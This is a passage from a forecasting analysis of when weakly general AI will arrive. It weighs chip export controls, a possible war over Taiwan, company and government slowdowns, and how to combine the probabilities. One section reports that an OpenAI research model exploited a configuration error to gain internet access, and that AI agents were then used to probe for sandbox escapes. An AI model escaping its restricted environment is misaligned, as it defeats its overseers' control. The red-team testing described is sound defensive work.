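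The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. American AI companies can therefore keep building in those countries.

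The limit of 750 chips would slow a Chinese company training a frontier model, but it leaves plenty for smaller projects. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The same training run would take about five months on 750 similar chips. Running an existing model through the four tests, or fine-tuning it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, would need far fewer chip-hours.

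Enforcement is uncertain because a company could challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services. BIS now claims that renting computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale has been illegal since 2023, which could scare operators into stopping before anyone challenges the claim.

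### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and modify them), so the estimate also roughly indicates how far open models trail.

A developer can be severely short of chips and still be only months behind the leader. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a third of the leader's effective compute is about five months behind (ln 3 / ln 15 of a year). With a tenth, the lag is about ten months. These lags stay constant only while both developers' compute grows at the same rate.

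#### The case that controls work

Chinese developers complain about a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more computing power to research.

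Prices in China suggest that export controls are restricting the supply of advanced chips. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay more than $112,500 per chip if they could easily get H200s through legal channels or make do with Chinese chips.

Chinese production is also small by comparison. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 80% of an H100's processing power, so the total would equal about 480,000 H100s. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

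A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may have kept Huawei from reaching its target. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks of HBM, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China's main memory maker would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips, not counting any stacks Huawei had stockpiled or could smuggle in.

#### The case that they fail or backfire

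Smuggling is probably extensive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. More recently, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, this would be over a million chips. This estimate is second-hand and its method isn't clear, so it deserves limited weight.

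Prosecutions cover only a small part of the illegal chip trade. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026) describes a case unsealed in December 2025 that involved $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Enforcement also conflicts with the government's wish to sell chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

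Critics also argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James reports that Chinese chips are already taking over the domestic market. More revenue lets Huawei and its suppliers improve their products, and could eventually reduce US influence over Chinese AI. Kessler made a related argument for permitting H200 sales, which he said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

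The evidence fits a delay of months in Chinese AI better than it fits a complete failure of the controls or a lasting block. But the American rules aren't the only cause, because the Chinese government now turns away chips that the US government has approved. Either government could change its restrictions without the other, so a forecast of when the first Chinese system will pass the four tests should treat them as separate causes.

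### Effects on the first system anywhere

The forecast date is when the first system from any developer qualifies. If an American system would qualify in September 2027 and a Chinese one in April 2028, delaying the Chinese system by a year doesn't change that date. Export controls can still change it by indirectly affecting when the American system qualifies, or by delaying a Chinese system that would have qualified first. The effect sizes below are rough guesses.

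| Route | Direction | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Chinese competition and open models | Later | Up to 9 days |
| Lower revenue for chipmakers | Later | Close to zero |
| More chips for American buyers | Earlier | Up to 2 weeks |
| Chinese retaliation over minerals | Later | Almost nothing before 2028; 2–4 weeks at the upper quartile |
| Faster Chinese chip production | Earlier | Close to zero before 2029 |

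Export controls that weaken DeepSeek would hardly slow OpenAI, because American companies mostly race each other. Open models matter more for this question than their overall quality suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so a hobbyist who wants full control over fine-tuning for the Atari game might well start from a Chinese one. If there is a 10% chance that the first system to pass is built this way, and controls delay it by three months, the average delay is about nine days, or less if another system passes in the meantime.

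Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. The company made a net profit of $65 billion that quarter and could lose those sales without cutting its research. Chinese companies also buy weaker chips that need no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

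Export controls can leave more supply for customers outside China if the factories can make products those customers want. If the controls gave American developers 10% more effective compute, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the developers would be ahead by ln 1.1 / ln 15 of a year, or 13 days. The true gain is probably smaller, because leading American companies prefer newer chips to the H200, and the January rule already forbids exports that would delay American orders. Freeing up memory is more valuable. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to memory contracts.

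China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium. These materials are used in magnets, power electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths. It suspended both measures in November 2025 for about a year, so a forecaster would need to check whether it renewed the suspensions.

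A ban would take time to affect AI, because manufacturers hold stocks and can buy some materials through other countries, but it could later slow the construction of chip factories and data centres. Halving compute growth, as considered earlier, would delay a late pass by 8 to 17 months. If there is a 10% chance that a minerals dispute causes a slowdown that severe, and half of the late scenarios depend on better models, the average delay at the upper quartile is 0.4 to 0.85 months.

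If export controls encourage China to make more chips, the world's supply would grow and Chinese developers would become stronger rivals. But Huawei's planned output for 2026 was tiny compared with American companies' supply, and new factories take years to build. The extra production could therefore lead to an earlier pass only if no system had passed by about 2029.

Some of these effects push in opposite directions, and none is large. The best adjustment to the median is zero.

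### When a new rule is announced

A forecaster should first check whether and when a rule takes effect, since some never do. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and repealed it 18 months later. Anyone who changed a forecast when the rule was announced would have had to change it back. For the November 2026 rule, the key date is 17 February 2027, when existing rental arrangements start to need a licence.

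Exemptions often matter more than a rule's stated scope. The November rule affects data centres in dozens of countries, but it exempts American companies in the five newly added countries and lets Chinese customers rent up to 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates with an exception for preapproved companies. American companies are planning large data centres there, so it would be worth checking whether they are preapproved.

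Enforcement of the November rule takes longer to judge. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve most of them or almost none. Smuggled chip prices in China are a useful check, because they should rise if the rule makes chips scarcer. Cancelled contracts are another. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks, which suggests some operators took the rule seriously at once.

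The most important question is whether the November rule restricts any developer that is close to passing the four tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train and run their models as before. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek may have to train more of their models in China, so someone forecasting the first Chinese pass might reasonably add a month or two. The rule justifies no change to a forecast for the Metaculus question, though a limit on how much computing power American developers could use at home could justify one.

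## War over Taiwan, other crises and agreed slowdowns

Most of the world's new AI chips come from Taiwan. A war there could stop AI companies' computing power from growing, but it wouldn't switch off the computers they already have. War is therefore a much bigger threat to a system due in 2029 than to one due in 2027. The slowdowns that companies and governments chose in 2026 are far milder, and they leave outsiders free to run the four tests on any released model.

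### Taiwan's share of chips and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes the processors that Nvidia and most other AI chip companies design. Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار.. الصراع الأمريكي الصيني في تايوان* cites Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan produces 62% of the most advanced logic chips, which process data, and that TSMC earns 70% of all contract chipmakers' revenue. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips above 90%. The two sources probably define "advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because no other manufacturer can make as many chips as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom need.

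An AI processor can't be used until a packaging plant joins it to its high-bandwidth memory. TSMC does most of this work too, with a process called CoWoS. TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, said in May 2026 that packaging had become the tightest constraint on AI chips and that Nvidia was reportedly using more than half of the year's CoWoS output. Even chips made in the United States go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

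TSMC's first Arizona chip factory reached high-volume production in late 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July 2026 the company raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, enough for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But 13 of the 25 plants TSMC was building in 2026 were in Taiwan, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future. So until about 2029, losing Taiwan would mean losing most new AI chips, including many of those made in Arizona.

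### How a conflict would reach the data centres

An invasion could wreck Taiwan's chip factories or scatter the engineers who run them, while a blockade would leave both in place but cut off their supplies. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution, interviewed for Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026), thinks China would prefer to take Taiwan without fighting. China could hold military drills, inspect ships and declare restricted zones until insurers and shipping companies stayed away.

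Chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, so a partial blockade at sea might not stop exports directly. Fuel is a bigger weakness. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and stores only about two weeks of natural gas, so power cuts could close the chip factories within weeks.

In Bloomberg Economics' worst scenario, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan costs the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. The American economy shrinks by 6.6% and South Korea's by 23%. South Korea's decline matters for AI because two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. A war could leave processors made in Arizona without memory as well as packaging.

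#### What the installed computers could still do

If sales of AI computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers sold about 60% of all existing AI computing power in the past 12 months. Losing a year of supply would keep the world's total at its present level instead of letting it grow 2.5-fold. Chips that had already left Taiwan would help for a while. If three months' worth were waiting to be installed, they would add about a quarter to the computing power in use.

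In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with better algorithms supplying a threefold gain. With no new chips, only the algorithms improve, so progress runs at roughly ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of its former pace. Each year without new chips therefore delays progress by about seven months. The delay could approach 12 months a year if better algorithms depend on ever more compute for experiments.

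### Could a war hasten AI?

The opposite argument is that a war would make governments treat AI as a weapon, spend heavily on it, and remove permit requirements and safety rules. Some voters who endorsed the "earlier" label on Metaculus's Taiwan entry may have had this in mind.

Forecasters expect governments to get more involved. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was 19 February 2028, with quartiles at July 2026 and July 2033. But forecasters gave only an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project. Fewer than 100 people had forecast on each question, so both estimates are rough.

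Money would help little at first, because chips would be in short supply, but a government could quickly take computers from other uses. Suppose it doubled the amount available to the leading developer for training and research by closing consumer services and commandeering other companies' data centres. Doubling effective compute would bring progress forward by ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. The developer would get this gain only once, while the delay from having no new chips would keep growing.

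| Time without new chips | Progress lost | Gain from reassigned computers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.3 months ahead |
| 5 months | 3.0 months | 3.1 months | about even |
| 12 months | 7.1 months | 3.1 months | 4 months behind |
| 24 months | 14.3 months | 3.1 months | 11 months behind |

The table's assumptions favor the second argument, because they have a government acting on the first day and engineers moving their work without trouble. Even so, a war could bring AI forward only slightly, and only in its first few months. The two effects cancel out after about five months, and after a year the delay is more than twice as large as the gain. Over five years the delay should exceed the gain by much more, because new factories take years to build and state money can't buy their chips until then. The exception is a short conflict that leaves TSMC's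 plants intact. Chip supplies would then return while the extra funding continued, and progress could be faster than without the crisis.

Secrecy further weakens the case for an earlier date, because only a publicly described system counts and a government at war would have good reason to classify its best models.

### How likely a conflict is

Public assessments disagree, partly because they cover different events. In their 2026 annual threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. In July, Senator Tammy Duckworth warned that an economic blockade in 2028, presented as a maritime safety measure, was more likely than an invasion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

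Some of President Trump's advisers were more worried after his May summit with Xi Jinping. One told Axios there was now a "much higher likelihood" of a move on Taiwan within five years. The Western Journal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan In The Next Five Years?* reports that Adam Savit of the America First Policy Institute thought an invasion in that period unlikely, because a landing on that scale is extremely difficult and failure would endanger the regime. In October, *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argued that many observers overstate the danger.

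None of these statements is a probability, and a blockade or an accidental war could still happen even if there is "no current plan to invade". The relevant event for this forecast is a conflict that stops most of Taiwan's chip exports for several months. An assumed hazard rate of 2.5% a year gives about a 5% chance of such a conflict by the end of 2028 and 12% over five years. Someone who accepts the White House advisers' view could reasonably double the rate.

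### What a small chance of war does to a forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of weakly general AI arriving by the end of 2028 is 60% without a war and 35% with one. If the chance of war is 5%, the overall probability is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 35%, or 58.75%. A war would lower the probability by 25 percentage points, but because war is unlikely, the risk of one lowers the overall forecast by only 1.25 points. Even a 20% chance of war would leave the forecast at 55%.

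How much a lost percentage point delays a forecast date depends on how fast probability is accumulating around that date. Where it is accumulating quickly, the delay is only weeks. In the tail, the late part of the forecast where little probability remains, the delay can be most of a year. The next table also uses invented numbers, with a 5% chance of war throughout.

| Date without war | Chance of arrival by then if war comes | Combined chance | Monthly rise in probability | Resulting delay |
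|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (50%) | 35% | 49.25% | 1 point | 3 weeks |
| Upper quartile (75%) | 50% | 73.75% | 0.5 points | 2.5 months |
| 95% point | 75% | 94% | 0.1 points | 10 months |

The three-week adjustment is too large for the crowd's actual median of September 2027, which should move by only a day or two. At a hazard rate of 2.5% a year, there is only about a 2% chance that a war starts before then, and it would have had little time to affect the models that companies were training. A forecaster who starts from the crowd's dates may not need to adjust at all, since users who worry about Taiwan have presumably already allowed for it.

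### The Iran war as a test case

The 2026 war with Iran gives some evidence about how a blocked shipping route affects AI. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Prices jumped, supply chains were disrupted and investors became fearful. In May, Trump was still hoping China would help open the strait, according to a security analyst quoted by The Western Journal.

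Chip factories were vulnerable because Qatar normally produces nearly a third of the world's helium, which they use for cooling, and supplies much of the natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. Both are shipped through the strait. Chip production kept growing despite any shortages, though it might have grown faster without the war. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose sharply in the third quarter. In September, according to IntelliNews, a TSMC executive said demand was the reason the company could not keep up, even though it was adding capacity five times as fast as usual.

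The war also put data centres in the Gulf at risk, but the leading companies' largest known training sites are in the United States. Damage in the Gulf would have disrupted service to regional customers much more than the training of the next frontier model.

Forecasts for weakly general AI barely changed in response to the war. The median date on Metaculus slipped by about ten weeks between March and June 2026, which the passage of time alone can explain. Good news about new models in the spring could have hidden a small effect of the war, but a large effect should have been visible.

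This is only mildly reassuring about Taiwan. Manufacturers can ration helium, draw on stocks or pay more for it, and power stations can burn other fuels. Nobody could replace TSMC's output like this, because no other supplier is close to its size.

### Pauses inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea within nine hours.

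Anyone can endorse a slower pace without acting on it, so the steps that followed are better evidence. Some of these steps affect how soon a model becomes capable, while others affect only when customers can use it or when the public hears about it.

| Step in 2026 | Effect on capability | Effect on release or public description |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos, February to June | Little | Later general release, but an earlier public description |
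| OpenAI pauses frontier training for 11 days, to 1 October | Up to 11 days at one company | Probably similar |
| White House accord, September | None directly | Possible short delays for audits |
| US–China alert channel, agreed in September | None | None |
| Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Days for research overall | Up to six weeks for that model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research | Slight | None |

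The Mythos case shows why a delayed release may not matter for the Metaculus question. METR published results for a preview version in May, before the general release. If that model had been the first to qualify, the public description would have set the date, even though most people couldn't yet use it. But holding a model back keeps hobbyists from trying it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it could postpone a pass that nobody inside the company was looking for.

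#### OpenAI's 11 days

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October.

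This pause did interrupt capability work, because it stopped people from using the best models as well as training them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. But the pause can have directly delayed OpenAI by at most 11 days, and its rivals kept working.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that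 Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Its model predicts that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can use the six weeks to test better methods on smaller models, and the eventual training run will benefit from them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 further transfers under way. These transfers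 could slow its research more than the postponement does.

The delay to one particular model could matter more for the Metaculus question than the delay to research in general. UA.News cites a suggestion that the effects of a longer pause could show up in the second half of 2027, when the crowd's median falls. If this model had a 20% chance of being the first to qualify, a six-week delay would make the average date about eight days later (0.2 × 42 days). The true figure is lower because a rival's system could qualify in the meantime.

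The essay also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that applying this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic could still announce the new model or test it on an Atari game during those 14 days.

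Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. The blog also notes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before presenting it as a safety measure. As the blog concedes, the prospectus is also some of the best evidence that the delay is real, because misleading investors is legally risky. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

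### Government limits

The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal controls in place, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. These commitments don't cap computing power or capability, so they would delay a model only if an auditor found a problem and the company chose to act on it.

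The dialogue between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The talks might eventually lead to limits on development, but they haven't yet.

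#### Proposed laws

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that would do more. They would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

Lifland's group estimates that such a wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates assume that the rule applies from January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous because Congress has not yet passed it. Companies could still release a model during the wait, so the rule could delay weakly general AI only by slowing the research behind later models.

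Enforcement may be weak as well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He also complains that the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies lack the full employee-like access the companies promised.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, would hardly affect this question. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. The four tests require roughly the performance of an educated person, so a system could pass them all without approaching such a limit.

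Companies might prefer to agree on a slowdown themselves, but competitors who jointly restrict output can break antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation would remove the legal doubt and bind companies that don't want to slow down.

#### A full pause

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland would rather the United States paused AI research as soon as possible and then tried hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. A text from Fudan University gives the usual objection to stopping alone, that a company falls behind its rivals without making AI safer overall. It describes a proposal for leading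 laboratories in several countries to stop together, with a way to verify that they had.

A binding international pause before the crowd's median date of September 2027 is very unlikely, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. But the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. A forecaster might put the chance of a long pause before late 2029 at 5% and assume it would cut the probability of weakly general AI arriving by the crowd's upper-quartile date from 75% to 55%. Including that chance lowers the overall probability by one percentage point. If the probability is rising by half a point a month then, the upper quartile moves two months later.

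The cut is no larger than 20 points because a pause would probably apply only to new frontier models. Someone with an existing model, an emulator that can be paused and enough money could still attempt *Montezuma's Revenge*, and few governments would think to forbid it.

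## Combining the factors into a forecast and revising it

The question resolves only if a system can pass the four tests, somebody shows or credibly claims that it can, and the panel accepts the evidence. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives a forecast with a median in 2028. The least certain step is whether anybody will run the tests, and it affects the date more than chips, wars or export rules do. The inputs below are illustrative guesses made in early December 2026, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

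### Three steps to a resolution

Suppose there is an 85% chance that some public system can pass all four tests by the end of 2027. If one can, there is a 50% chance that by then somebody has demonstrated it or the developer has confidently said that the system can pass. If that has happened, there is an 80% chance that the panel will agree. The chance of an accepted pass by the end of 2027 is then 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 34%.

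| By the end of | A public system can pass | Someone has shown or claimed it, if so | The panel accepts it, if so | Accepted pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| 2027 | 85% | 50% | 80% | 34% |
| 2028 | 95% | 70% | 85% | 57% |
| 2030 | 98% | 88% | 90% | 78% |

The 50% for 2026 mostly reflects doubt about whether current models can time their jumps in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and another year of model improvements should remove much of it. A run would cost an AI company little but has little commercial value, so even odds of seeing one by the end of 2027 seem fair. The panel could still insist on a strict Turing test, or decide that a chatbot with a game-playing program attached isn't one system. The chance that it accepts a claim rises in later years because a developer whose claim fails can try again with a better model.

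Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The table implies a 42.5% overall chance of a demonstration or claim by the end of 2027 (0.85 × 0.5). Multiplying by 85% again would lower the forecast from 34% to 29%, because it would count the doubt about capability twice.

Splitting an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster answered 7% because the science, the timetable, public adoption and the measurement all had to work out. But such steps often succeed together, since people are more likely to want a really good vaccine. If four steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four succeed is about 6% if they are independent, but 50% if they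 always succeed or fail together. Multiplying separate chances for the four tests would likewise make the estimates in the first column of the table too low, because a better model tends to do better on all of them.

With that caution, splitting a question into sub-questions seems to help. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that it improved AI forecasters' Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. All of the questions resolved within about three months, so the result is only suggestive for forecasting the date of weakly general AI.

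### From probabilities to dates

The cumulative probability is 34% at the end of 2027 and 57% at the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. Reaching 50% takes 16 of the 23 percentage points added that year. If those points accumulate evenly, the median is about 70% of the way through the year, in September. The same method puts the lower quartile in September 2027 and the upper quartile in September 2030.

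These are dates for the accepted demonstration or claim, but the question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities first became public. If the system in an accepted run has typically been public for four months, every date moves four months earlier, which gives a median of May 2028 and quartiles in May 2027 and May 2030. The probability of a date before the end of 2027 rises from 34% to about 42%, because it now includes runs through April 2028.

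This adjustment also leaves about 10% on dates that have already passed, in case a qualifying system is already public. The crowd's October forecast put about 27% on such dates. Many of the successful runs in 2027 would use a model that is public today, and the 34% already includes those runs, so adding a separate guess for existing systems would count them twice.

The estimate of a four-month gap could easily be wrong. If the successful team fine-tunes a model and the panel treats the result as a new system, the gap would shrink to nearly nothing. It would be longer if somebody showed that an older model could also have passed, though few people will spend money testing an obsolete model.

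### Which input matters most

Because the three inputs multiply, raising any of them by a tenth raises the forecast by a tenth. They differ in how far a reasonable person could move them. These are the effects on the 34% for the end of 2027 when one input changes and the others stay fixed:

| Input | Plausible range | Resulting forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public system can pass | 65% to 95% | 26% to 38% | 12 points |
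| Someone shows or claims it | 20% to 80% | 14% to 54% | 41 points |
| The panel accepts it | 50% to 95% | 21% to 40% | 19 points |

Finding out whether anybody plans to run the Atari test is therefore more useful than reading another paper about time horizons. For the end of 2030, however, the panel's strictness matters most, because somebody will probably have tried the test by then. An acceptance chance of 60% would cut that year's forecast from 78% to 52%.

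The inputs can also be correlated. Better models make a run cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a forecaster who raises the first input should usually raise the second a little.

#### A late data centre and a willing laboratory

Suppose every new AI data centre opens a year late from now on. Few models released in 2027 would depend on those sites, so the chance of a capable system by the end of that year might fall from 85% to 80%, which would lower the forecast from 34% to 32%. Even if all AI progress stopped for a year, leaving that chance at 50%, the forecast would still be 20%.

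If one leading laboratory decided to run the Atari test properly, the chance of a published success, given a capable model, might be 90% instead of 50%. That would raise the forecast by 27 points, to 61%. A few employees could make that decision, yet it would change the forecast far more than a year's delay to the whole industry's data centres, which would lower it by two points.

The original 50% already allows for such a decision. It could combine a 30% chance that a laboratory with a capable model runs the test, a 90% chance that the run succeeds, and a 33% chance that somebody else manages it if no laboratory does. If all the leading laboratories ruled out a run, the forecast would fall to about 22%.

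### Counting each factor once

Before adjusting for a factor, a forecaster should check whether the starting estimate already includes it.

| Starting estimate | What it already contains | What might still need adding |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in METR's time horizon | Past growth in computing power, better algorithms, past help from AI | A break in any of these |
| The AI Futures Project's dates | AI-assisted research | Deliberate slowdowns |
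| The Metaculus median | Whatever active users knew and thought relevant | News since they last forecast |

AI-assisted research is the easiest factor to count twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks models will play the game well enough after three more doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months each, the doublings would take 10.8 months, until late October 2027. She then reads that AI makes research at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, divides 10.8 by 1.7, and gets mid-June 2027.

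But METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time while AI was already helping researchers, so she should add only the extra help she expects. If AI made research 1.4 times as fast during the period METR measured, and she expects 1.7 over the coming year, the pace rises by a factor of 1.7/1.4, or 1.21. The three doublings then take 8.9 months and end around the start of September, about two and a half months later than she had calculated.

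After the same check, the remaining factors change the illustrative forecast as follows:

| Factor | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable agent chains | 0 (already in the capability estimate) | 0 |
| AI-assisted research | 0 (already in the capability estimate) | 0 |
| Slower growth in computing power | about 0 | −1.5 points |
| Export controls | 0 | 0 |
| War over Taiwan | less than −0.5 points | −2 points |
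| Long agreed pause | about 0 | −1 point |

The figures for 2030 are based on a 50% chance of slower growth in computing power, a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance of a long pause. War could also stop computing power from growing, so the 50% must exclude slowdowns caused by war to avoid counting them twice. Together, the adjustments lower the 2030 forecast from 78% to about 73%. They move the median a week or two later and the upper quartile about six months later, to November 2030 on the question's dating.

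#### Averaging with the crowd

An average of several people's estimates is probably more accurate than a forecaster's own. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of predictions from a 2022 tournament, found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's.

Metaculus's October forecast gives about a 54% chance by the end of 2027 and 65% by the end of 2028, if the probability is spread evenly between the median and upper quartile. The illustrative forecast gives about 42% and 59%. Averaging the two gives 48% and 62%, with a median around the end of February 2028. Equal weights are arbitrary, but nobody has a track record on this question that would justify better ones. The adjustments for war and pauses apply only to the forecaster's own half of the average.

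### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast assumes that some event happens, but it doesn't usually measure what that event causes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, separate three quantities:

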